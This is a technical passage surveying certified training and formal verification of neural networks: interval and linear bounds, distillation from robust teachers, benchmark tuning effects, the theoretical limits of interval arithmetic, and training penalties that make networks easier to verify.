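At w = 1 the zonotope's range is [0, 1.5], which proves the rule without any change to the network. This range has width 2 − 0.5w for w up to 2, so training to shrink it would increase w. The IBP range has width 2 + w, so training to shrink it would decrease w. The choice of bound therefore affects which network training produces, as well as how easy the proof is.

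Even a small output set may lie entirely outside the region the rule allows, so the proof has to use the set's position as well as its size.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial training pushes the margins at the bad points ever higher, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when they are infinite. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the network a finite target instead. They first train a teacher, a network of the same design, with adversarial training, and freeze it. The student then learns from the loss

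(1 − α) × KL(teacher at the original image, student at the attacked image) + α × ℓ(b from IBP).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The search modifies the image to attack the student, while the teacher receives the original. The student learns to match, on the attacked image, the robust teacher's answer on the original.

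Melis and colleagues prove that the KL term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. For each class score, the gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree, so if the teacher gives one class 90% and another 5%, the target margin between their scores is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Once the student reaches that margin, the KL term stops increasing it, which lets the IBP term tighten the intervals further.

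The KL term compares the student with the teacher rather than with the correct label, so it is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the teacher misclassifies an image, the KL term trains the student to make the same mistake, and only the IBP term counteracts this.

The IBP term makes the student verifiable. The five teachers resisted attacks well, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not verify any of them on any of the first ten images it tried. The students, which have the same architecture, could be verified on a large share of the test images.

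### When does a low loss prove anything?

| Loss | What it examines | Never below the true worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Points found by a search | No |
| IBP, worst-case term | The whole ball | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP, worst-case term | The whole ball | Yes |
| SABR | A small box around a point found by a search | No, unless λ = 1 |
| TAPS | The whole ball in the early layers, a search in the rest | No |
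| MTL-IBP | A point found by a search, averaged with the whole ball | No, unless α = 1 |
| Set-based training | The size of a set that encloses all outputs | No, although the set itself is sound |
| Adversarial distillation | Agreement with a teacher, averaged with the whole ball | No, unless α = 1 |

Even in IBP and CROWN-IBP, only the worst-case term is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true worst-case loss, and only once the radius has reached its target. Gowal and colleagues mix in the loss at the original image, which can bring the total below the true worst-case loss.

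When the loss contains only the worst-case term, a value of ℓ(b) below ln 2 (about 0.69) for an image proves that the network classifies the whole ball around it correctly, because the sum of e^(−b_i) is then below 1 and so every b_i is positive. If the loss averages 0.1 over the training set at fixed weights, at most about 14% of the images (0.1/0.69) can have a loss of ln 2 or more, so the bound proves that the network classifies the balls around at least about 86% of them correctly. This does not guarantee anything about balls around new images.

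A low SABR or TAPS loss gives no such proof, because the search may have missed a violation. A low enough MTL-IBP loss can give a proof in principle. Its adversarial part is never negative, so the total divided by α is an upper limit on the IBP part. But with α = 0.05, the loss on an image would have to fall below 0.035, and computing the IBP bound directly is simpler. In practice, the proof for all three methods comes from a verifier that runs after training, usually one that uses branch and bound.

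Batch normalisation can also make the loss describe a different network from the finished one, because it rescales each layer with statistics from the current batch during training but with stored averages afterwards. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found that published programs often used one set of statistics for the ordinary loss and another for the robust loss, so the two parts of the loss described slightly different networks. Their shared code library for certified training, *CTBENCH*, computes both with the same batch statistics. A proof for the finished network still requires a new calculation with the stored averages.

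A sound bound also covers only the inputs in the training region. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies networks that read text of any length and keep a running internal state. Some parts of that state change so slowly that their effect hardly shows within a training document, so a bound computed on such documents misses errors that build up over longer texts. Xie and Alanwar train on a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a perturbed passage placed before the document. On one task, minGRU, a simple type of network, had nearly as many proofs with the repeated passage as without it, and its clean accuracy was above 80% in every run. With Mamba, a better-known design, the same loss lowered clean accuracy to below 78% in two of three runs.

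## How much can certified training guarantee, and at what cost?

Researchers usually test certified training on small photographs. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP, which averages an adversarial loss and an IBP loss. Mao and colleagues report the clean accuracy of a seven-layer network of the same type after ordinary training and after PGD adversarial training.

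| Images | Radius | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 41.21% | 27.81% |

At a radius of 2/255, each colour value can change by up to two of its 255 steps, which is less than 1% of its range. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Even counting only whole steps, a ball can contain 5^3,072 images, about 10^2,147, and a proof covers all of them. A person would hardly notice the differences between them. But the proof does not cover the same photograph shifted by one pixel or taken in different light, because such changes usually move some values by much more than two steps.

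Certified training lowers clean accuracy by about eight percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and 34 points at 8/255, compared with ordinary training. The drop is much smaller on MNIST. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train a network for a radius of 0.3, and it reached 98.54% clean and 93.80% certified accuracy, compared with 99.50% clean accuracy for ordinary training. The drop is probably small because most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 leaves dark and light pixels easy to tell apart.

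At 2/255, the certified network has no proof for about a third of the test images. It misclassifies 16.5% of all test images even when they are unchanged. It classifies another 10.9% correctly, but the verifier found a misclassified image in the ball around each of them. The verifier ran out of time on the remaining 6.6%. At 8/255 it ran out of time on only 1.3%, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

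Certified training does not necessarily make a network more robust than adversarial training does. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network withstood a strong set of attacks on 35.93% of the images, and a stronger form of adversarial training reached 42.48%. Both figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. The certified network is proved robust on at least 35.49% of the images, but at this radius certified training gives over 20 points less clean accuracy than adversarial training.

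Other networks do better on two of the three benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ReLU network, but they list 40.39% for SortNet, with 54.84% clean accuracy. SortNet limits how fast its outputs can change and does not use ReLUs. It has an advantage only at the larger radius, and reaches just 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

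### How much of the progress came from tuning?

A training run has many settings, such as the weight on the IBP loss, the learning rate and the number of passes over which the radius grows. Researchers often tuned these settings for their own method, then compared it with published results for older methods that had been tuned less or checked with a weaker verifier. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from better tuning.

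Mao and colleagues corrected for this in *CTBENCH* by giving every method the same training schedule, the same verifier and a systematic search for good settings. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, earlier papers had reported 92.98% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP and 93.62% for the newer MTL-IBP. After retuning, both reached 93.90%. The researchers also found that networks trained with different methods tend to fail on the same images.

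*CTBENCH* still compared one network per method, which makes the comparison harder to interpret when a method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, retuning raised certified accuracy from 63.24% to 64.41% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.11% to 78.82%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which accuracy matters more to the user.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network from the same method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method on each benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training runs, using a statistical model to choose which settings to try next. To save computation, they estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete methods during the search and used a complete verifier only on networks from the resulting front.

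This table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For the last column, Kaulen and colleagues picked a network from each front that compares well with the *CTBENCH* result.

| Method | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
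| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

In the earlier papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 9.3 points higher than CROWN-IBP's. *CTBENCH* reduced the difference to 7.3 points, and the longer search to 3.6. One reason is that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the loss on unmodified images to the worst-case loss, a step that mattered a great deal for both older methods. Training for a radius slightly larger than the test radius also helped in several cases.

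Earlier studies had undertuned newer methods too. On TinyImageNet, SABR's certified accuracy was 20.46% in the original paper and 20.96% in *CTBENCH*, but Kaulen and colleagues reached 28.86%, with much higher clean accuracy. At the two smaller radii, SABR tended to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

At 8/255, progress has nearly stopped. All four methods contribute networks to the combined front, and IBP, the oldest, is among the best when clean accuracy matters more. One IBP network had 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. An MTL-IBP network, trained with a newer loss, had about three points more clean accuracy (54.18%) but no more certified accuracy (35.27%).

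### Why the published figures are too high

Many of these results are also flawed because researchers chose the settings by looking at performance on the test images. With hundreds of trials, some settings will suit those images by chance. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice in their main study so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. To measure its effect, they repeated the search for CIFAR-10, tuning on a random fifth of the training images and using the test images only at the end.

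At 2/255, every front from the second search was worse than its counterpart from the first, and at 8/255 almost every one was. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. If the networks in the second search also trained on fewer images, that could explain part of the difference. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the share of new photographs with a proof is likely to be lower than the published figure.

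Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points, so they ignore differences smaller than that. By this standard, the *CTBENCH* figures for MTL-IBP and TAPS at 8/255 (35.41% and 35.25%) are tied.

### What a robust teacher adds

In adversarial distillation, the network learns from an adversarially trained teacher. Melis and colleagues report 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, their certified accuracy was on average 0.37 points above the best earlier ReLU result they list, a difference within the noise Kaulen and colleagues measured.

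*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) provides stronger evidence, because each result in its main comparison is an average over six training runs. Its method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the values that the teacher passes to its last layer, whereas Melis and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities. CC-Dist adds this imitation term to the loss of CC-IBP, the close relative of MTL-IBP that averages margins.

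| Images and radius | CC-IBP, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

The teacher mainly improves clean accuracy. It raises certified accuracy by about a percentage point or less, and at 8/255 the gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

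Melis and colleagues also compared the two approaches using the same teacher and software. At 2/255, their method had 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist had 59.80%. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43%, so most of the 5.4-point difference probably comes from the teacher and settings. In the direct comparison, CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy on both datasets.

In a separate comparison of single networks, De Palma tried to verify the teachers on 500 test images per benchmark and succeeded on 1.2% of the images at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% for TinyImageNet. Networks from adversarial training can therefore sometimes be verified, although the students did far better.

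### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

All the certified ReLU networks above were trained with IBP, although it is the loosest of the common bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* compares five bounds by training the same MNIST network with each for a radius of 0.3. It measures the tightness of each bound by applying it to an ordinary network at many radii and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy, so a larger area means a tighter bound.

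| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the final shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A short theorem in the paper shows that the problem lies in the search for weights. If one bound is at least as tight as another on every network, it certifies at least as many images with the same weights. With a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter bound would therefore never certify fewer images. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, so the weights that IBP training found have at least 86.8% certified accuracy under hBox, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%.

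One obstacle is that the tighter bounds can jump, as CROWN's does in the earlier example with a small bias. hBox jumps too, because it keeps the exact equation of a stable neuron but replaces an unstable neuron with an interval. Take the function

ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + 1) on [−1, 1].

At b = 1, both neurons are stable and hBox computes the output as exactly 0. At b = 0.99, the first neuron is unstable and hBox's range becomes [−2, 1.99], although the true range is only [−0.01, 0]. IBP gives about [−2, 2] in both cases. IBP's bounds are loose, but they change smoothly, so gradient descent can optimise them.

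The other obstacle is sensitivity: the loss curves strongly as the weights change. DeepZ avoids the jumps but still gave the lowest certified accuracy. It bounds an unstable neuron with lines of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits on the neuron's input. These limits depend on all the earlier weights, and the slopes from successive layers multiply, so a gradient calculated at one point can become misleading after a small step. In the paper, attempts to repair the bounds often fixed one property but made another worse.

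### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small, normally distributed random changes to those weights. The paper proves that this average is continuous and differentiable if the original loss doesn't grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima less sharp.

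The function ReLU(x + w) + 1 on [−1, 1] illustrates the problem. CROWN's lower bound is 1 when w is zero or negative, but it equals w when w is positive. If training tries to raise this bound from w = 0.2, gradient descent increases w because the slope is 1, and the bound reaches 1 only when w does. Lowering w to 0 would also raise the bound to 1 with a much smaller change, but the gradient does not show this.

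Averaging over random changes with a standard deviation of 0.25 turns the slope at w = 0.2 into about −0.37, so training now lowers w. With a standard deviation of 0.05 the slope is still almost 1, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is about 0.19, so both have the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small image classifier, where a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

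Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so two methods, PGPE and RGS, estimate it from random samples. PGPE needs only the value of the loss, while RGS also uses its gradient and runs up to 40 times faster. In one comparison, certified accuracy with CROWN's bound rose from 90.04% without smoothing to 91.53% with PGPE and 91.88% with RGS. IBP's looser bound reached 91.23% without smoothing, only 0.65 points below CROWN's best result, and did worse with smoothing.

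This supports the explanation that the shape of the loss limits how well tighter bounds work. But a year later, Mao and colleagues still judged IBP the most effective bound for training.

### What interval bounds can prove in principle

The loose bounds also raise the question of whether IBP can bound every function tightly, given good enough training. In the running example, IBP's range is loose for the original form and exact for 1 − ReLU(−x), so tightness depends on how the network computes the function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs can be approximated by a ReLU network with nearly exact IBP bounds. For any tolerance δ above zero, some such network has IBP limits within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set.

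This is stronger than an ordinary approximation theorem, which guarantees that an accurate network exists but not that a method needing little compute can verify it. However, the proof constructs the network directly and does not show that gradient descent would find it or how large it has to be.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) seems to conflict with the earlier result. It proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over these points that IBP cannot prove.

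A small example shows how both theorems can be true. Suppose a network must give a positive output at 0 and a negative output at −2 and 2. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) does this, and its output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1. For a ball of radius r around 0, IBP's lower limit is 1 − 2r, because IBP assumes both ReLUs can equal r at the same time. At r = 0.6 the output is positive throughout the ball, as specified, but the limit is −0.2, so the proof fails.

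Another network can prove this specification:

1 − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2.5 ReLU(−x − 0.6).

Both ReLUs are zero throughout the ball, so IBP gives exactly 1. But at r = 0.85 the true minimum is 0.375 and IBP's lower bound is −0.25, so this network meets a specification that IBP cannot prove. Moving the bends further out would fix the failure at this radius, but IBP would still fail over a smaller range of radii closer to 1. For any fixed radius below 1, there is a network of this kind that IBP can verify, but each such network has some other radius at which IBP fails.

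In the existence theorem, the network is chosen to suit a given function and tolerance, whereas Mirman and colleagues choose the specification after the network is fixed. An engineer who knows the specification in advance is in the first situation, which is more favourable, provided the specification leaves some slack for the tolerance.

Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of O(1/α) points, separated by a distance of 2, that no such network can classify with an IBP proof for balls of radius α. The balls do not overlap, so by the existence theorem some network still has such a proof, but it must have more than one hidden layer.

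### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) helps explain why training with a loose bound works. Unlike the comparison above, it defines tightness as the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are very loose.

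In the running example, ReLU(x + 1) − w × ReLU(x), the true width at w = 1 is 1 and the IBP width is 3, so the tightness is 1/3. The penalty on the IBP bound can push w down to 0.5. The true range is then [0, 1.5] and the IBP range is [−0.5, 2], which raises the tightness to 0.6. Melis and colleagues summarise the paper's finding in more general terms, saying that training with IBP makes a network's IBP bounds tighter and other kinds of training do not.

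The paper derives its theory for networks made only of linear layers. Suppose an input of such a network reaches the output by two routes, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −0.5. Changing the input by 1 changes the output by 0.5, but IBP adds the absolute values and allows for a change of 1.5. IBP is exact only if all routes from an input to an output have the same sign. Training for tight bounds therefore discourages routes that cancel each other, which restricts what a network of a given size can compute. The existence theorem does not remove this restriction, because it puts no limit on the network's size.

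The evidence is mixed on whether a wider network can compensate for the restriction. On TinyImageNet, Ladner and colleagues list 28.35% certified accuracy for a wider version of the seven-layer network and 27.81% for the standard one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider version did slightly worse, with 34.60% against 35.49%.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, because Lipschitz-based methods do better there and distillation added little. If so, the limitations must involve network size, training or data, since the existence theorem rules out a general limit on what IBP can prove for large networks. The theorem also assumes the target function is known at every input, whereas a CIFAR-10 network has to learn it from 50,000 labelled photographs.

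## Can training make a network easier to verify?

Certified training makes one particular bound tight, often by changing the function that the network computes. But the difficulty of a proof also depends on how the weights represent the function, so training can be designed to produce a representation that is easier to verify.

### The same function in a harder form

Relusplitter, the tool that turns stable neurons into unstable ones, gives the clearest evidence that representation matters. The following identity, which holds for every z, shows how such a rewrite is possible:

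z = 0.5 + ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z).

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the first neuron is stable and outputs x + 1. Applying the identity to x + 1 gives

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5) − ReLU(x).

The outputs on the region are unchanged, but the network now has three unstable neurons instead of one. CROWN found the exact range [0, 1] for the original network. For the rewritten one, even the best choice of slopes gives [−0.125, 1.25], so a verifier has to branch to prove f(x) ≤ 1.

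The 2026 verification competition included 120 Relusplitter instances, which used a mixture of networks from older benchmarks and rewritten copies that are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, proving 96 and refuting 24. SuperSimple, which never branches, also found all 24 counterexamples but completed only 28 of the 96 proofs. A search for counterexamples only has to run the network, and the rewrite leaves its outputs unchanged. The rewrite may not account for all the missing proofs, because some may have been too hard for SuperSimple even on the original networks.

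### A penalty for unstable neurons

Training can instead make neurons stable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), by Xiao and colleagues, identifies the number of ReLUs that need branching as the main bottleneck in exact verification. They expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching.

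Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of unstable neurons directly, because a count changes in jumps. Even finding out whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, as *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) explains. If one adds a ReLU after a network's output, that ReLU is on for the whole region exactly when the output is never negative there, which is itself a verification problem. Training therefore uses computed limits l and u on each neuron's value before the ReLU. Xiao and colleagues add up this penalty over the neurons:

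−tanh(1 + l × u).

The product l × u is negative when zero lies strictly between l and u, so the limits cannot be used to prove that the neuron is stable. In the running example, the stable neuron ReLU(x + 1) has limits 0 and 2, so its penalty is −tanh(1), or about −0.76. The unstable neuron ReLU(x) has limits −1 and 1, so its penalty is −tanh(0) = 0. Training can lower the total by making the second neuron stable.

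If that neuron has an adjustable bias b, its limits are b − 1 and b + 1. Its penalty is −tanh(b²), which falls as b moves away from zero in either direction. At b = 1 the neuron is on throughout the region, with the same loss of fit as in POLICE. Unlike POLICE, the penalty encourages stability but does not enforce it.

Xiao and colleagues added the penalty to adversarial training. According to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026), this reduced the number of unstable neurons and considerably sped up verifiers based on mixed-integer programming, which need a yes-or-no variable for every unstable neuron. The speed-ups date from 2018, so they are a poor guide to how much the penalty would help today's leading tools.

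Later researchers looked for ways to use stability without retraining. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* uses CROWN to find stable neurons and removes them before verification. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, object that earlier stability methods change the network, so the verifier no longer checks the original one. Their method keeps the original network and looks for neurons that become stable as the verifier divides the problem. The objection matters less to a developer who is still choosing the weights than to someone who receives a finished network.

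### Sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues also made the weights sparse, meaning many of them are zero. They used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the loss, and pruning, which sets small weights to zero.

Small weights matter more to interval bounds than to typical outputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each between −1 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. On real data, most of these contributions may cancel. IBP's bounds must cover the case where they all have the same sign, which widens the neuron's interval by 10 on each side. Pruning these weights removes that width and may change the typical output very little.

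An L1 penalty is a crude way to get this effect, because it treats weights the same wherever they are in the network. In Tsay's experiments with five hidden layers, even the weakest L1 penalty raised the average test error to 33 times that of an ordinary network. But in a separate test on a facility-planning problem, the weakest L1 penalty slightly improved the predictions.

### Weights of one sign

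Intervals also become loose when positive and negative weights cancel. *T4V* (Lin, Ivanov and colleagues) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −0.01 and 0.01. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the next takes five times the first sum minus three times the second. The result is −4x₁ − 4x₂, which lies in [−0.08, 0.08], but IBP gives [−0.28, 0.28].

Lin and colleagues prove that this error disappears in a chain of linear layers if all the weights within each layer have the same sign. ReLUs do not change this, because they never decrease as their input increases. IBP is exact for 1 − ReLU(−x), for example, because the only weight in each layer is −1.

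Strictly requiring non-negative weights would be very restrictive, because every output would have to be monotone and all outputs would have to move in the same direction when any input increases. A classifier's margin also subtracts one score from another, which reintroduces mixed signs at the last step. Lin and colleagues therefore use a soft constraint that penalises negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones. After training, the remaining negative weights were close to zero.

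They measured "verifiability", the share of images for which a verifier either proved or refuted the rule within a time limit. On MNIST, with a 60-second limit, verifiability reached up to 90% for networks with two hidden layers. Small amounts of the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, but larger amounts lowered it more, especially in a network with five hidden layers. When they combined the penalty with IBP training, results for the deeper network also varied widely between random seeds.

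### An architecture with its own fast verifier

A designer can instead choose an architecture that makes some proofs easy whatever the weights are. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. ReLUs can compute the minima because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). On its region, the running example is a lattice with a single group:

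min(x + 1, 1) = (x + 1) − ReLU(x).

For each group, one linear program finds the highest value that the group's minimum reaches in the region. The largest of the M results is the network's exact maximum, so a rule of the form f(x) ≤ c can be checked without branching over neurons. A lower limit is harder to prove when there are several groups, because different groups can determine the output in different parts of the region.

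The 2026 competition included 32 instances with lattice networks, each having two inputs and one output. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, supplied them as ordinary fully connected networks, which hides their lattice structure from the verifier. Five general-purpose tools still settled all 32, so a specialised verifier isn't necessary at this size. The benchmark provides no evidence about accuracy, because its networks are random rather than trained.

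### Training for a tighter relaxation

Tsay studies surrogate models, which are networks that replace a hard-to-evaluate function in an optimisation problem. The solver has to find the network's minimum over a fixed box. This is closely related to verification, because the exact minimum determines whether f(x) ≥ c everywhere in the box, for any given c.

Tsay tests three penalties:

- **Interval width** is the average of u − l over the hidden neurons. In the running example both widths are 2.
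- **Distance to stability** is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron, and zero for a stable one. It is 0 for ReLU(x + 1) and 1 for ReLU(x).
- **Relaxation gap** is the difference between the network's output at a training point and the lowest output that the solver's linear relaxation allows there. At x = 0 the true output is 1, but the relaxation lets ReLU(x) be as large as 0.5, so the gap is 0.5.

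The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and the weakest setting of each penalty. The figures for unstable neurons and solving time are for the two-input Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. Test error and training time are relative to a network without a penalty and averaged over three functions.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons, of 125 | Time to find the minimum | Test error | Training time |
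|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| L1 | 123.3 | 1,304 s | 32.86 | 1.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues' penalty | 124.5 | over 1,800 s | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Distance to stability | 101.2 | 492 s | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Interval width | 99.3 | 470 s | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Relaxation gap | 125.0 | 592 s | 0.90 | 10.9 |
| Width and gap together | 99.8 | 2.5 s | 0.89 | 10.3 |

The number of unstable neurons explains only part of how hard a network is to verify. The width penalty and the combined penalty left almost the same number of unstable neurons, but the solver was nearly 200 times faster with the combined penalty. The gap penalty alone left every neuron unstable but still helped, because a tighter relaxation lets the solver discard more cases early.

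None of Tsay's three penalties raised the average error at this setting, but stronger penalties did. When the combined penalty was 100 times as strong, the solver took only 0.01 seconds, but the average error was 43 times that of the ordinary network.

Xiao and colleagues' penalty hardly helped here, which Tsay attributes to a weak gradient. The region is the function's whole domain, so the intervals are wide, and tanh is almost flat for wide intervals. With limits of −5 and 5, the penalty equals 1 to about 20 decimal places, and a small change in either limit has practically no effect on it. The distance to stability is 5 for the same limits and falls steadily as either one approaches zero. The tanh penalty probably works better on small balls around images, where the intervals are narrower.

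On the facility-planning problem, the strongest width penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons in a five-layer network from 125 to 19 and the solving time from 702 seconds to 0.19 seconds. It also lowered the prediction loss by about 7%. Tsay's gains were measured with a mixed-integer solver on networks of at most 250 hidden neurons. The penalties also rely on IBP, whose intervals become looser as networks get deeper.

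### How the training method affects later proofs

The CORA benchmark in the 2026 competition could test these ideas on classifiers. Its developers trained one architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, on three image datasets using ordinary training, IBP training and set-based training. The best tools settled 152 of the 180 instances, proving 25 and refuting 127. The competition's summary table combines the results for all three training methods, so it does not show which made verification easier.

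*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) does compare training methods, but for a more specific purpose. If a rule has to hold when any few pixels change arbitrarily, each choice of pixels creates a separate region to verify. Proof sharing avoids checking every region through every layer. The verifier stores a box of hidden values, called a template, for which it has already proved the condition. If all the hidden values for a later region fall inside that box, the condition holds for that region too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

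A neuron that is unstable for one region is also unstable for any template that contains that region's values. A template for many regions therefore has all of their unstable neurons, and if these differ too much from region to region, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues measure this with jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a given fraction of the regions.

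They trained networks with seven layers of 200 neurons by six methods and tested 1,000 choices of pixels for each of 100 images. Templates generally covered more regions in networks from certified training, including SABR and TAPS, than in networks from ordinary or PGD training. In the second layer on MNIST, a template covered roughly 80% of the regions for TAPS but less than 60% for a method designed for changes within a patch. Coverage was usually higher where joint stability was higher. However, the early layers of the ordinary and PGD networks on CIFAR-10 had high joint stability but low coverage, because intervals can give a neuron the same sign and still differ in position and width.

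The time savings were modest. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, chooses where to use templates and was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier fixed strategy. Compared with using no templates, it made verification 2.1 times as fast for one patch-trained MNIST network but no faster for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Networks that suit proof sharing can still be hard to verify. Das and colleagues left networks trained with SABR or TAPS out of their final speed tests because their verifier could prove far fewer of the pixel-change rules for those networks. SABR and TAPS usually train for small changes to every pixel, so the structure they create may not help much with large changes to a few pixels.

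### Is a network that is easier to verify also safer?

Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing any of their outputs, which shows that difficulty and safety are separate properties. A network that is easy to check can also be unsafe. The best straight-line fit to the running example needs no unstable neurons, so a verifier can determine at once that it breaks the rule f(x) ≤ 1.

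When a quick search misses a counterexample, stable neurons help the verifier find it by leaving fewer cases to examine. A verifier can therefore settle many instances even when the rule holds in few of them. In the CORA benchmark, the best tools settled 84% of the instances but proved the rule in only 14%. Lin and colleagues point out that a network with little robustness can score well on verifiability because counterexamples are easy to find, so they measure resistance to attack separately.

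In the experiments, adding the sign penalty to ordinary training improved resistance to attack. On MNIST networks that already used IBP training, it made verification easier but somewhat reduced robustness and accuracy. Any safety benefit was therefore a side effect that depended on the rest of the loss.

A network can also become easier to verify by losing its ability to predict. With the strongest L1 penalty on Tsay's facility-planning problem, the solver needed only 0.03 seconds for the smaller networks, the fastest time of any method. But their prediction loss was about ten times as high as without a penalty, because they had become nearly constant functions. Tsay therefore compares solving times only between networks that predict about equally well. For a safety rule, the comparison also needs to include the share of specifications that the verifier proved true, because if the verifier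 refutes a specification, however quickly, the engineer still has to change the network.

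## How are safety rules and control requirements trained in?

A controller has to obey rules over its whole operating range, whereas the image classifiers in the last few sections have to keep their answer fixed in a small ball around each photograph. ACAS Xu, for example, must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near and directly ahead, whatever the other measurements are. Such rules often combine conditions with "and", "or" and "if", so the designer first has to turn each rule into a number that gradient descent can lower. The operating range is also so large that a single bound over all of it is usually too loose to prove that the rules hold.

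### From a logical rule to a loss

A differentiable logic is a recipe for translating a statement into a loss. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed the one that Flinkow and colleagues later used for their drone controller. A true statement has a loss of zero, and a false one has a positive loss. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists the translation rules:

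| Statement | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |
| not (a ≤ b) | loss of b < a |
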